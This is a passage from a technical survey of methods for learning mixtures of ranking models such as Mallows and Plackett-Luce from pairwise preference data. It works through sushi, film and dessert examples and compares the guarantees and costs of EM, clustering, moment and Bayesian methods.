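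To test the fit, they drew new people from the true mixture, computed the log-likelihood of these people's full rankings under the fitted types, and divided it by the log-likelihood under the true types. A ratio of 1 means the fitted types predict the rankings as well as the true types do. All the ratios they plot are below about 1.25. The ratios fell as people revealed more comparisons or as more people took part, and rose with the number of types, since each type then had less data. A ratio near 1 doesn't guarantee that the fit recovered the true types, because different mixtures can predict rankings about equally well.

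The fits also improved as the number of items rose from 10 to 100, which Lu and Boutilier attribute to transitivity. With ten items, five comparisons that link six of them in a chain use a ninth of all the pairs and leave most of the ranking undetermined. A chain through all 100 items determines the whole ranking with only a fiftieth of the pairs.

A second reason is that adding items made the simulated people more alike within each type, which made the types easier to tell apart. This effect comes from the simulated data, not the algorithm. At φ = 0.8, the loosest setting in these tests, a person is expected to reverse 35% of the pairs in their type's reference ranking with 10 items but only 7.5% with 100. Boehmer and colleagues warn about this effect in mixtures and list Lu and Boutilier's work among the studies that keep φ the same while changing the number of items.

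### Six types of sushi eater

In the sushi data set, 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. Lu and Boutilier fitted mixtures to 3,500 of these rankings and used the other 1,500 for validation. Because the rankings were complete, the researchers could hide comparisons at random and see how much worse the fit became. With full rankings, six types gave a good fit.

| Share of people | φ | First three | Last |
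|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 0.66 | Fatty tuna, salmon roe, tuna | Sea urchin |
| 15% | 0.74 | Shrimp, sea eel, squid | Sea urchin |
| 17% | 0.61 | Sea urchin, fatty tuna, sea eel | Cucumber roll |
| 18% | 0.64 | Fatty tuna, tuna, shrimp | Sea urchin |
| 16% | 0.61 | Fatty tuna, sea urchin, tuna | Cucumber roll |
| 18% | 0.62 | Fatty tuna, sea urchin, salmon roe | Cucumber roll |

The types differ most clearly on sea urchin. Three types, which together include about half the people, rank it last, and the other three rank it first or second. A single reference ranking would have to put it in one place. Lu and Boutilier also see a link between liking sea urchin and liking salmon roe, but the first type in the table ranks salmon roe second and sea urchin last.

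The best average log-likelihood of a validation ranking was about −13.7, compared with −15.1 if all 3.6 million possible rankings were equally likely. The mixture therefore makes a typical person's ranking about four times as probable as random guessing would, which leaves most of the variation between people unexplained.

The fits remained good when each person revealed only 30% to 50% of the 45 comparisons among ten items, or about 14 to 23 answers. At 20%, or nine answers, the fits were much worse, except for mixtures of one or two types. The same percentage would be more informative with a hundred items, because more of the missing answers could be inferred by transitivity. The comparisons were hidden at random, so these results don't show how well the method works when people choose what to compare.

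### Film types, and why φ = 0.98 isn't close to random

The MovieLens experiment used the 200 films with the most ratings and the 5,980 people who had rated at least one of them. Lu and Boutilier turned the star ratings into comparisons, fitted mixtures of one to 20 types to the data from 3,986 people, and compared the mixtures on the remaining 1,994. The mixtures with ten and five types did best.

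With five types, the mixing proportions ranged from 0.13 to 0.24. The types overlapped a good deal, and both *The Shawshank Redemption* and *The Usual Suspects* were in the top 20 of all five. The second type leaned towards older films, and its top 20 had an average release year of 1970. The fifth leaned towards quirky comedies and violent films, with an average of 1992. Even if the types improve the fit, they may not correspond to real groups.

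The dispersions were 0.98 for four of the types and 0.97 for the fifth. Lu and Boutilier call these "extremely high, approaching 1" and the sushi dispersions reasonably low, but φ isn't comparable between 10 items and 200. Each reversed pair multiplies a ranking's probability by φ, and 200 films have 19,900 pairs, compared with 45 for ten kinds of sushi. The formula for the expected distance puts both data sets on the same scale, where 0% means everyone holds the reference ranking and 50% means rankings are random.

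| Model | Items | φ | Expected share of pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightest sushi types | 10 | 0.61 | 22% |
| Loosest sushi type | 10 | 0.74 | 31% |
| Fifth film type | 200 | 0.97 | 24% |
| Other film types | 200 | 0.98 | 30% |
| Film type with the φ of the tightest sushi types | 200 | 0.61 | 1.5% |

By this measure, members of a film type agree with each other about as much as members of a sushi type do. If the film types had the same φ as the sushi types, their members would agree about almost everything.

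Boehmer and colleagues found the same pattern in daily music charts from Spotify. φ was about 0.6 for charts with 50 to 60 songs and about 0.8 for charts with 160 songs, although the level of disagreement was the same. They recommend reporting the expected distance, as a fraction of its value for random rankings, instead of φ. The film figures are still less certain than the sushi ones, because most people had rated only some of the 200 films and the model filled in the rest of their rankings.

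### Predicting the missing answers

A recommender system needs to predict which items a person would prefer among those they haven't compared. To test this, Lu and Boutilier fitted six types to the 3,500 full sushi rankings and took 1,000 other people whose rankings were not used in the fitting. They revealed a random share of each person's comparisons, added those that follow by transitivity, and used Gibbs sampling to predict the rest. The loss for a missing comparison is the probability the model gives to the wrong answer, so random guessing would give a loss of 0.5.

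| Comparisons revealed | Known after transitivity | Neighbours among the missing pairs | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20% | 0.43 |
| 25% | 42% | 25% | 0.35 |
| 50% | 76% | 42% | 0.39 |
| 75% | 92.5% | 66% | 0.44 |

The second and third columns follow from Lu and Boutilier's counts of missing pairs. Their text gives 83% for the last row, but those counts imply 92.5%.

The first 25% of the answers reduce the loss from 0.43 to 0.35, but it then rises because the remaining questions are harder, not because the model is getting worse at predicting. Transitivity fills in the easy ones. If two kinds of sushi are far apart in a person's ranking, many others lie between them, and the answers about those usually settle the pair. When people revealed 75% of their comparisons, only 11 of the 15,000 pairs at least five places apart were still missing. Nothing lies between two neighbours,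 so their order stays unknown unless the person reveals it directly. Preferences between neighbours are also the hardest to predict.

Even a perfect model would do badly on them. Suppose it knows a person's type and their whole ranking except for the order of two neighbours. The two possible rankings differ on only one pair, so the one that agrees with the reference ranking has probability 1/(1 + φ), and the expected loss is

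2φ / (1 + φ)².

For φ = 0.62, this is 0.47. Since two thirds of the missing pairs in the last row are neighbours, a loss of 0.44 leaves little room for improvement under this model. The loss also makes the predictions look worse than they are. In the same example, the order with the higher probability under the model is correct 62% of the time.

Measuring how much each extra answer helps would require keeping the test questions fixed while revealing more of the other comparisons. The experiment also doesn't compare the six types with a single type, so we can't tell how much of the accuracy comes from dividing people into six types.

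### AMPx: borrowing from other people's answers

*Workload-Driven Learning of Mallows Mixtures with Pairwise Preference Data* (Stoyanovich, Ilijasic and Ping, 2016) changed both the sampler and the way of finding the types. Its sampler, AMPx, inserts items one at a time, as AMP does, but also uses the rest of the data. Before inserting the i-th item of the reference ranking, it looks at people whose order for the first i items is known and counts how often they put that item in each position. It then averages these frequencies with AMP's probabilities, giving the frequencies more weight when they come from more people.

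In the best version, AMPx-S, the counts also include the full rankings that the sampler has drawn. They use only the latest ranking drawn for each person, so later draws soon replace the early, inaccurate ones.

Stoyanovich and colleagues tested the samplers on simulated people of a single type with a known reference ranking, and measured how accurately and quickly each sampler recovered φ. All versions came close to the true value, but AMPx-S was the most accurate. In the hardest case, with 50 items, φ = 0.2 and 70% of the data missing, it needed 16 rounds of EM on average, compared with about 29 for the basic version of AMPx. It was never slower than AMP and was often 30% to 40% faster. An accurate φ doesn't guarantee accurate rankings for each person, because AMP's errors depend on the answers that person has given, while the frequencies describe people in general.

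Stoyanovich and colleagues replaced K-means and repeated fitting with *affinity propagation*, a clustering method that also determines the number of groups. Each person is in effect matched to a representative whose answers resemble their own, and people with the same representative form a type. The program then estimates each type's reference ranking and dispersion separately. This avoids fitting a mixture for every possible K, but it assigns each person entirely to one type, even if their answers fit two types almost equally well. Similarity is the number of comparisons that two people share, so people who answered different questions look dissimilar even if they agree about everything.

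On the sushi data, affinity propagation also did best with six types. The average log-likelihood on test rankings was between −14.4 and −13.8, depending on how many comparisons were missing, compared with −14.3 to −13.7 for Lu and Boutilier's method. The whole fit took 20 to 40 seconds. Stoyanovich and colleagues applied their method to 50 sets of film rankings from online workers, each covering up to 20 films. It found one type in 28 of the sets, two types in 20 and three types in the other two.

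## Which other methods recover the types, and what do they guarantee?

Lu and Boutilier's EM algorithm accepts any consistent set of comparisons, but it can stop at a local optimum and is not guaranteed to find the true types. Several other methods have such guarantees, but they usually need more data or stricter assumptions.

### Clustering people by their net wins

If we knew each person's type, we could fit an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to each group. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, therefore sort people into groups first. Two people with the same tastes may have answered entirely different questions, so Wu and colleagues summarize each person's answers by each item's *net wins*, the number of times the person chose it minus the number of times they rejected it.

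Suppose two diners rank four desserts in the order pie, brownie, cheesecake, doughnut, and a third ranks them in the opposite order. The first diner compares the pie with the brownie, the pie with the cheesecake, and the cheesecake with the doughnut. The other two diners compare the three remaining pairs.

| Net wins | Pie | Brownie | Cheesecake | Doughnut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner 1 | +2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
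| Diner 2, same tastes | +1 | +2 | −1 | −2 |
| Diner 3, opposite tastes | −1 | −2 | +1 | +2 |

Diner 1 has no questions in common with the others, so matching answers question by question can't show who is similar to diner 1. But the distance between net wins is 3.5 for diners 1 and 2 and 4.5 for diners 1 and 3, so diner 1 is closer to diner 2 by this measure.

The full method has five steps:

1. Draw two random samples of the answers, each containing about half of them. The first is for sorting people and the second for estimating scores, which keeps chance patterns in one step from distorting the other.
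2. Compute everyone's net wins from the first sample and put them in a table with a row for each person and a column for each item.
3. Replace the table with the closest one in which every row is a combination of the same K patterns. If there are K types, the expected net wins have this form, so most of what this step removes is noise.
4. Pick a person at random and group them with everyone whose row is within a set distance. Repeat with the remaining people until there are K clusters, and assign anyone left over arbitrarily.
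5. Fit a Bradley-Terry model to each cluster by maximum likelihood, using the second sample.

Net wins work well because they remove much more noise than information. With m items, there are m(m − 1)/2 possible answers but only m net wins. Random errors point in all directions, so net wins keep only about 2/m of the errors' squared length, or 2% for 100 items. They keep almost all of the real pattern if utility gaps are small, because choice probabilities are then nearly proportional to the gaps. Even if people never make mistakes, net wins keep about two thirds of the real pattern's squared length.

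Some people will still end up in the wrong cluster, but Wu and colleagues prove that the fitted scores stay close to the true ones, with an error that grows in proportion to the share of misplaced people.

### How many answers does clustering take?

Wu and colleagues prove that their method accurately estimates the scores of almost everyone if the number of comparisons from each type is on the order of

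K × max(m, n) × log m × (log n)².

This is close to the best possible when there are few types. Even if the clusters were known, estimating a type's scores would take on the order of m comparisons, and a person who answers no questions can't be assigned to a type. The proof assumes that the types are equally large, the survey picks pairs at random, and each type's utilities are random draws from a limited range.

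The formula describes how the requirement grows, but the constant in the theorem is far too large to use in planning a survey. With two types, 1,200 people and 1,200 items, each person would have to answer about 365,000 of the 719,400 possible questions. Even then, the theorem would guarantee only that at most one person in seven is misplaced.

The method does much better than this in simulations. Wu and colleagues measured how many answers per person each method needed to misplace fewer than 5% of 1,200 people. Clustering by net wins needed far fewer than the same kind of clustering on the raw comparisons. K-means applied directly to the raw comparisons never came close to finding the types.

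They also tried the method without telling it the number of types. Using too few clusters merged different types and produced large errors, while using slightly too many did little harm. With far too many, each cluster had too little data. They suggest increasing the number of clusters one at a time and choosing the number at which the estimated scores change least. In this test, each of 120 people answered about 357 questions, many more than most surveys could include. All the tests used simulated data, so they don't show how well the method works when some people fit no type well.

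### Three answers from each person

Moment methods estimate averages over the whole population and solve for the types from those averages. They don't need to decide who belongs to which type, so each person can give just a few answers. The earlier calculation with covariances was a simple moment method, but it worked only because the two types were equally common. Adding averages over three questions removes that restriction.

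Count each answer as +1 or −1 and subtract the population's average answer to that question. Then multiply each person's three results together and average the products over everyone. Call this average κ, and let c₁₂, c₁₃ and c₂₃ be the covariances between the questions. For two types with mixing proportions π and 1 − π,

κ² / (c₁₂ × c₁₃ × c₂₃) = (1 − 2π)² / [π(1 − π)].

In the earlier Bradley-Terry mixture, 30% of diners lean towards ABC and 70% towards CBA. The covariances for the three dessert questions are 0.168, 0.093 and 0.168, and κ is 0.045. The ratio is therefore 0.76, so the mixing proportions must be 0.3 and 0.7. The covariances then give the differences between the types, and the average answers give each type's probabilities.

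With more types and questions, the averages over three questions form a cube of numbers called a *tensor*, which is the sum of K simple pieces, one for each type. If the types' answers differ enough, the tensor can be split into such pieces in only one way, whereas a table of covariances can usually be split in many ways.

In *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data*, Oh and Shah use tensor decomposition to find each type's pairwise probabilities, even though each person answers only some of the questions. They then convert the probabilities to scores with an algorithm called RankCentrality, which uses a random walk that moves from item i to item j at a rate proportional to j's chance of beating i. In the long run, the time spent at item i is proportional to its Bradley-Terry score sᵢ, because the flow from i to j, sᵢ × sⱼ / (sᵢ + sⱼ), then equals the flow back.

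The drawback is that averages of three answers are hard to measure. In the dessert example, estimating the covariance of 0.168 with a standard error of 10% takes about 3,300 diners, but estimating κ with the same relative precision takes about 48,000. Wu and colleagues report that Oh and Shah's guarantee requires on the order of K^1.5 × m³ comparisons per type, compared with K × m for estimating the types' scores by clustering, ignoring logarithmic factors. With K = 4 types and m = 100 items, the first number is 20,000 times the second. The proofs show only that these numbers of comparisons are sufficient, so the methods may differ much less in practice. Oh and Shah's guarantee also holds only under a condition on the types.

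### Matching chosen frequencies

Zhao and Xia use the *generalized method of moments*, which lets researchers choose which frequencies to match, such as how often people rank the pie first and the brownie second. The algorithm searches for the parameters that minimize the sum of squared differences between the predicted and observed frequencies.

The identifiability theorem described earlier lists formats that determine two Plackett-Luce types, and the algorithm uses two of them. The first combines top-two lists with comparisons of every pair, which gives 134 equations for 19 unknowns when there are ten items. In the second, people choose their favourites from sets of two, three and four items. The algorithm splits the ten items into three groups of four that share one item, and matches 17 frequencies in each group. The shared item puts the scores from all three groups on the same scale.

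Zhao and Xia prove that these estimates are *consistent*, meaning they approach the true parameters as the number of people grows, provided no score is arbitrarily close to zero. The theorem covers only two types and doesn't give the number of people needed. It also applies to the best match overall, but a numerical search may find one that is only locally best.

The method is fast because it reads the data only once, to count frequencies, and the search that follows takes no longer for a million people than for a thousand. In simulations with two types and ten items, the errors shrank towards zero as the number of people grew, but more slowly than those of an earlier version that used top-three lists. Zhao and Xia note that such lists are usually more informative but harder to collect, because picking favourites from many items takes people longer than ranking a few. When full rankings were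 available, both new sets of frequencies gave more accurate estimates than the top-three version and took only slightly longer.

### EM for Plackett-Luce types

In a Bradley-Terry mixture, EM refits each type's scores using everyone's answers, weighting each person's answers by the probability that the person belongs to that type. It doesn't need to complete anyone's ranking.

In a Plackett-Luce mixture, each person answers from a single full ranking. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Plackett-Luce Mixtures from Partial Preferences*, therefore drew several full rankings consistent with each person's answers, much as Lu and Boutilier do for Mallows types, and tried two ways of drawing them.

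One method adapts repeated insertion and has the same weakness as AMP. Suppose the pie, brownie and cheesecake have scores of 1, 2 and 3, and a diner prefers the pie to the cheesecake. The brownie should come first with probability one third, but insertion puts it first with probability two thirds. Liu and colleagues correct this with Metropolis steps, like those in MMP.

They also prove an upper bound on the number of steps this takes for partitioned preferences over the items a person has compared. The bound is on the order of η^(m²), where m is the number of those items and η is the ratio of the largest score to the smallest. For ten items and η = 2, this is about 10³⁰ steps. The actual number may be much smaller, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

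Their other sampler uses an equivalent description of the Plackett-Luce model, in which each item has a random utility and the items are ranked by utility. An item's utility is the logarithm of its score plus noise from a *Gumbel distribution*. The sampler redraws one utility at a time, keeping it below those of the items the person prefers and above those of the items they like less, so the ranking always agrees with the person's answers. One pass through the items takes time proportional to m, but Liu and colleagues could not bound how many passes are needed.

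In their experiments with a single type and ten items, this Gibbs sampler was slightly faster and more accurate than the corrected insertion sampler. With three types and six items, it was faster and about as accurate. In both tests, people revealed half of their comparisons, and transitivity filled in some of the rest. Liu and colleagues report that with 75% of the information, their method's mean squared error was only 6% higher than that of the best method using full rankings. On the sushi data, the fit to new people improved with each added type up to five, the most they tried.

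The sampling makes the method slow for large surveys. Zhao and Xia found it much slower than their generalized method of moments on large data sets, even when they drew only one completion per person and ran three rounds of EM. But it accepts any consistent partial rankings and any number of types, while their method needs particular formats and exactly two types.

### A better starting point for EM

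With full rankings, EM doesn't need to sample completions, but it still needs a good starting point and an efficient way to refit the scores. *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Nguyen and Zhang, 2023) addresses both problems.

To find a starting point, they convert each ranking into a list of ones and zeros that records which item wins each pair. They reduce these lists to a few dimensions and group them by K-means. Wu and colleagues got poor results from clustering raw comparisons in a similar way, but full rankings leave no comparisons missing. Within each cluster, the log odds that one item beats another estimate the gap between their utilities. A least-squares fit then finds the utilities that best match all the gaps.

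For the refitting step, Nguyen and Zhang treat a ranking of m items as m − 1 choices, starting with the favourite from the full set, then the favourite from the rest, and so on. An algorithm called *Luce spectral ranking* uses these choices to build a random walk like the one in RankCentrality. It computes new scores from the time the walk spends at each item, rebuilds the walk with those scores, and repeats until the scores settle. Nguyen and Zhang weight each ranking by its probability of belonging to the type, and prove that the result is the exact weighted maximum likelihood estimate.

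Nguyen and Zhang's guarantee for the whole method is more limited. They prove that the starting point is accurate in a special case where the types are equally common and differ on only some of the items. If the types differ on enough items, the starting error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. EM then approaches the true types if it starts close enough to them, but they do not establish how close it must start.

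The paper that introduced EM-LSR compares it with three other algorithms. Like EM-LSR, EMM maximizes the exact likelihood, but it uses an older and slower procedure. EM-CML treats the pairs within a ranking as if they were independent, and EM-GMM matches pairwise frequencies. The table shows each algorithm's running time and the average log-likelihood of new rankings, where higher is better.

| Data | EM-LSR | EMM | EM-CML | EM-GMM |
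|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, 10 items | −13.64; 12 minutes | −13.77; 20 minutes | −14.00; 25 seconds | −13.77; 8 minutes |
| 25 films | −49.19; 1 hour | −49.19; 17.5 hours | −50.10; 41 minutes | −49.77; 7 hours |
| 100 films | −325.9; 3 hours | Timed out | −329.6; 7.6 hours | −331.5; 137 hours |
| 200 films | −787.2; 7 hours | Timed out | −799.0; 23 hours | Timed out |

EM-CML is by far the fastest for ten items, but its fit is worse. On the sushi data, EM-LSR assigns a typical new ranking about 1.4 times the probability that EM-CML does. With 100 or more films, EM-LSR is the fastest and most accurate. EM-LSR and EMM should agree if they start from the same place, so something other than the exactness of the refitting step must explain their difference on the sushi data.

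The film results are weaker evidence about real preferences. Most people had not rated most of the films, so Nguyen and Zhang used another model to fill in the missing ratings and then ranked the films by the completed ratings. The test therefore partly measures how well each algorithm reproduces that model's predictions.

Lu and Boutilier's Mallows mixtures also came close to the sushi result, with a best average of about −13.7 on a different set of held-out rankings. The choice between Mallows and Plackett-Luce types seems to matter little for these data.

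### Mallows types in polynomial time

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For Mallows mixtures, the algorithms with this guarantee use full rankings, which contain information that separate pairwise comparisons don't. Suppose half of diners belong to a type with reference ranking ABC and half to a type with CBA, and φ is 0.5 for both. Diners then split evenly on every pair, but ABC and CBA each make up 21% of the full rankings, while the other four make up 14% each.

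*Efficiently Learning Mixtures of Mallows Models* (Liu and Moitra, 2018) credits Awasthi and colleagues with the first such algorithm, which handles two types. It finds both reference rankings exactly and estimates the mixing proportions and dispersions to any chosen accuracy. Awasthi and colleagues put the frequencies with which items appear in different positions into a tensor. Because most of these frequencies are too small to measure with a realistic number of rankings, they used the larger ones to find the top of each reference ranking, then worked out the rest from there. Before their work, nobody had proved that two Mallows types are identifiable, even from unlimited full rankings.

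Liu and Moitra extended the result to any fixed number of types. Their method uses rankings in which certain groups of items each stay together. Within a single Mallows type, the orders inside these groups are independent, so their joint frequencies also form a tensor. The algorithm constructs statistics that isolate one type, estimates that type, subtracts its contribution from the data and continues with the others.

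This works because different Mallows distributions can't cancel out. Consider the square table with an entry φ^d(r, σ) for every pair of rankings r and σ. For two items, its rows are (1, φ) and (φ, 1), so its determinant is 1 − φ², which is nonzero when φ is below 1. Zagier proved in 1992 that the determinant is also nonzero for any number of items. Therefore, if all types have the same φ, two different mixtures can't produce the same distribution of full rankings. Liu and Moitra proved a stronger version that limits how close a small number of types can come to canceling out, then used it to handle types with different dispersions.

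Their main theorem requires at least 10K² items, which is 40 for two types and 360 for six. It therefore doesn't cover Lu and Boutilier's six types of sushi eater, who ranked only ten items. The theorem also requires the types to differ measurably from one another and from random rankings. The running time is a power of m whose exponent grows with the number of types.

Some of this difficulty is unavoidable. Let μ be the smallest *total variation distance* between any two types, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Liu and Moitra prove that learning the types to within μ can take on the order of (1/μ)^(2K−1) rankings. Ignoring constants, for μ = 0.1 this is 1,000 rankings for two types and 100 billion for six. The problem is easier if the types have clearly different dispersions, because the power of m then no longer grows with K, and 10 × K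 items are enough.

### How many comparisons must come from the same person?

Mao and Wu (2020), in *Learning Mixtures of Permutations*, ask how many comparisons each person must answer to reveal K types. They start with a simplified population in which everyone holds their type's reference ranking exactly and never makes a mistake. The answer is

⌊log₂ K⌋ + 1.

Two comparisons per person are enough for two or three types, and three are enough for four to seven types.

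The proof singles out a type by repeatedly halving the possibilities. If there are four types, they disagree on some pair of items, and one side of that disagreement has at most two types. If it has two, a second pair separates them. At most two answers therefore identify people of a single type, and another answer from the same people reveals that type's preference on any other pair. Mao and Wu turn this into an algorithm that builds the types' rankings by inserting one item at a time. For two types and ten items, it needs at most 89 groups of two questions, but many people have to answer each group.

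This is far fewer answers per person than the 2K − 1 in Rabani and colleagues' result, or seven for four types, but their result allows each type to answer at random with unknown probabilities. Mao and Wu also prove that some mixtures become indistinguishable with fewer comparisons per person. For two types, even full rankings of every three items can fail to distinguish mixtures, as in the earlier example with four desserts.

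Mao and Wu allow for differences within types by using full rankings drawn from a Mallows mixture. They recover the types' answers to small groups of questions, and the number of rankings needed grows only with the logarithm of m. The reason is easiest to see with a single type. If φ = 0.5, then for each pair at least two thirds of people agree with the reference ranking, however many items there are. A majority vote then has at least a 95% chance of getting every pair right with 123 rankings of ten items, 208 of 100 items or 291 of 1,000 items.

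More variation within types makes the problem much harder. When φ is close to 1 and the types are equally common, the number of rankings needed grows in proportion to

[1 / (1 − φ)]^(2⌊log₂ K⌋ + 2).

Moving from φ = 0.9 to φ = 0.99 therefore multiplies the requirement by about 100 for one type, 10,000 for two or three types and a million for four to seven.

None of this gives a practical algorithm. Even for two types, the number of rankings in Mao and Wu's theorem includes a factor of e raised to a power above a trillion. The bound on the running time includes m¹⁶ for two types and m²⁸ for three. The method also requires all types to have the same known φ. Mao and Wu expect that an unknown φ would not change the growth with log m, but their proof doesn't extend to types with different dispersions.

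### Bayesian Mallows mixtures

Bayesian inference produces a *posterior distribution* instead of the single best estimate that the methods so far produce. This distribution describes how probable each possible set of parameters is, given the data.

Suppose there is one type with φ = 0.5, and all six reference rankings of the three desserts are equally likely beforehand. Three diners rank the desserts ABC, ABC and BAC. The posterior probability of each reference ranking is proportional to φ raised to the power of its total Kendall tau distance from these three rankings.

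| Reference ranking | Total distance | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 1 | 58% |
| BAC | 2 | 29% |
| ACB | 4 | 7% |
| BCA | 5 | 4% |
| CAB | 7 | 1% |
| CBA | 8 | 0.5% |

Maximum likelihood would return only ABC. The posterior also gives about a one-in-three chance that the pie doesn't come first. With ten times as many diners in the same proportions, the probability of ABC would rise to 99.9%.

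A mixture with incomplete answers has too many possible solutions to list, so the program draws a long series of samples. At each step, it makes a small change to one part of the current solution, such as a type's reference ranking or dispersion, the mixing proportions, or a person's type or full ranking. It chooses or accepts changes so that, in the long run, each solution appears in proportion to its posterior probability. Vitelli and colleagues use this approach in *Probabilistic Preference Learning with the Mallows Rank Model*. One can then count things such as how often a film is in a type's top ten or a person belongs to each type across the samples.

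Crispino and colleagues' version of the model also allows for contradictory answers. *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model* presents a method that updates a set of weighted samples as new answers arrive, instead of starting again each time.

The samples eventually follow the posterior, but there is usually no useful limit on how long this takes. A run can stay near one set of types for a long time and miss another that fits equally well, much as EM can stop at a local optimum. Running the program from several starting points can expose this but can't rule it out. The labels "type 1" and "type 2" may also swap during a run. Averaging the samples would then blend the two types, so the analyst has to match the labels first.

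The posterior also depends on the assumed model. If people's tastes vary continuously and the analyst assumes three Mallows types, the program may report three types with high confidence.

### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods for a survey that needs more than one preference scale.

| Method | Data needed | Guarantee | Cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net-win clustering (Wu and colleagues) | Many random pairs from each person | Accurate scores for almost everyone, if types are equally large and have random scores | One matrix decomposition and K Bradley-Terry fits | Misplaces people who give few answers |
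| Tensor decomposition (Oh and Shah) | A few pairs from each of very many people | Accurate scores under a condition on the types | Number of comparisons grows with m³ | Averages over three answers are noisy |
| Generalized method of moments (Zhao and Xia) | Top-two lists with pairs, or choices from sets of two to four items | Consistent for two Plackett-Luce types | One pass through the data, then a numerical search | No proof for three or more types |
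| EM with sampled completions (Liu and colleagues) | Any consistent partial rankings | None for finding the true types | New samples for every person in every round | Local optima, and slow for large surveys |
| EM with a spectral start (Nguyen and Zhang) | Full rankings | Accurate start in a special case, and exact refitting | About 3 hours for 100 films | May still miss the best solution |
| Polynomial-time Mallows learning (Liu and Moitra) | Full rankings of at least 10K² items | Recovers all parameters for any fixed K | A power of m that grows with K | Needs too many items and rankings |
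| Groups of comparisons (Mao and Wu) | Full rankings, with the same known φ for all types | Exact reference rankings, with data growing as log m | m¹⁶ or more for two types | Constants too large for practical use |
| Bayesian Mallows mixture | Any partial rankings, including contradictory answers if the model allows errors | Correct posterior after enough steps, if the model is right | Long runs of repeated sampling | Runs that get stuck, and false confidence if the model is wrong |

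## Does a population really divide into a few types?

Most of these methods return however many types the analyst specifies, even if the population doesn't divide into types. Choosing the number of types, K, carefully doesn't solve this, because several types can fit the answers better than one even when people's tastes vary smoothly, or when people have the same tastes but differ in how attentively they answer.

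### Choosing the number of types

An extra type never worsens the best possible fit to the data used for fitting, so analysts need another way to decide when to stop. One is *held-out likelihood*, the fit to people left out of the fitting, which Lu and Boutilier used for the film data. Another is an information criterion, which penalizes each parameter. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion,

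BIC = (number of free parameters) × ln n − 2 × (log-likelihood),

where lower is better. A Bradley-Terry mixture has Km − 1 free parameters, so each new type adds m. With ten items and 1,000 people, another type must raise the log-likelihood by about 35 to lower the BIC. The penalty is less clear for Mallows types, because it isn't obvious how many parameters a reference ranking counts as. The best K may also lie outside the range the analyst tried. In an example from *PLMIX* (2016), which describes software for Plackett-Luce mixtures, every criterion was still improving at three types, the largest number in the comparison.

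A *Dirichlet process* prior lets the number of types change during the fit. Zuccato, Vinciotti and Vitelli (2026), in *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data*, use one with Mallows types. Their sampler reassigns people one at a time. A person joins an existing type with probability proportional to

(number of other members) × (probability of the person's ranking under that type),

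or starts a new type with probability proportional to ψ / m!. Suppose nine diners belong to a type with reference ranking ABC and φ = 0.5, and a tenth ranks the desserts CBA. With ψ = 1, the tenth diner starts a new type with probability 28%. With ψ = 0.1, the probability is 4%. The analyst chooses ψ, so the data don't determine K alone.

Zuccato and colleagues compared the Dirichlet process with a common alternative, which is to plot how far people are from their type's reference ranking for each number of types K and look for an "elbow" where the curve flattens. Each simulated data set had 100 people who each gave about 30 comparisons of 30 items. The people were drawn from three Mallows types, so there was a correct number of types to find. The Dirichlet process found three types in 26 of 30 data sets, and the elbow method did so in 10.

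When Zuccato and colleagues analysed real film ratings from 206 people, two, six and eight types all looked reasonable on the elbow plot, while the Dirichlet process gave two. It assigned an average probability of 0.68 to the correct order of held-out pairs of films, and an ordinary mixture with two types did equally well. They compared only these two models, so the test doesn't show that two types predict better than one or six. On a larger set of ratings from the same website, Lu and Boutilier got their best results with five and ten types.

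### One spread of tastes, fitted by two types

Suppose each diner has their own chance of choosing the pie over the brownie, and these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so there are no groups. If everyone answers three times, a quarter of diners never choose the pie, a quarter choose it once, a quarter twice and a quarter every time.

Now suppose half the diners choose the pie 78.9% of the time and the other half 21.1% of the time. This population produces the same four quarters, so we couldn't tell the two populations apart, however many diners we observed. With 100 diners, a two-type model would usually have a lower BIC than a one-type model, and a third type can't improve a perfect fit. The type assignments would also look convincing, because a diner who chose the pie all three times would have a 98% probability of belonging to the pie-loving type.

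If the evenly spread diners answer more often, a perfect fit takes more types.

| Answers per diner | Types needed | Chance of choosing the pie, by type | Mixing proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 21%, 79% | 50%, 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 11%, 50%, 89% | 28%, 44%, 28% |
| 7 | 4 | 7%, 33%, 67%, 93% | 17%, 33%, 33%, 17% |

More generally, if each person answers one question 2K − 1 times, K types can reproduce the results from any population, whatever its spread of tastes. Rabani and colleagues require at least 2K − 1 answers per person to learn K types, so a survey that only meets this minimum can't test whether the types exist. In this example, a fourth answer from each diner would make it possible to reject two types, but a test at the usual 5% level would need more than 700 diners to do so four times out of five.

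The estimated number of types can also grow with the number of people surveyed. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, studied Bayesian mixtures in which the assumed shape of each component is slightly wrong. They proved that, under mild conditions, the posterior probability of any particular number of components falls to zero as the data grow. If the analyst sets an upper limit, the estimate typically ends up at that limit. Their main examples are bell-shaped distributions of measurements. The result doesn't carry over exactly to rankings of a fixed set of items, because a mixture with one type for each possible ranking can match any population. But ten items have about 3.6 million possible rankings, so the estimate of K could still keep rising with sample size in any realistic survey.

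*Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) gives electrical recordings from several neurons as an example where a true number of components exists. With tastes, there is usually no outside reason to expect a particular number.

### People who blend several rankings

In the mixed membership model of Ding and colleagues, people don't belong to one type. Each person has weights w₁, …, w_K that add up to one, and chooses item i over item j with probability

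w₁ P(i over j | type 1) + … + w_K P(i over j | type K).

For every answer, the person draws a type according to these weights, draws a ranking from that type's Mallows distribution and answers from that ranking. A diner with weights of 0.7 on a type with reference ranking ABC and 0.3 on one with CBA, both with φ = 0.5, chooses the pie over the cheesecake 60% of the time. If each person puts all their weight on a single type, the population is an ordinary mixture. Even then, people draw a new ranking for each answer, so they can contradict themselves, which cannot happen in Lu and Boutilier's model.

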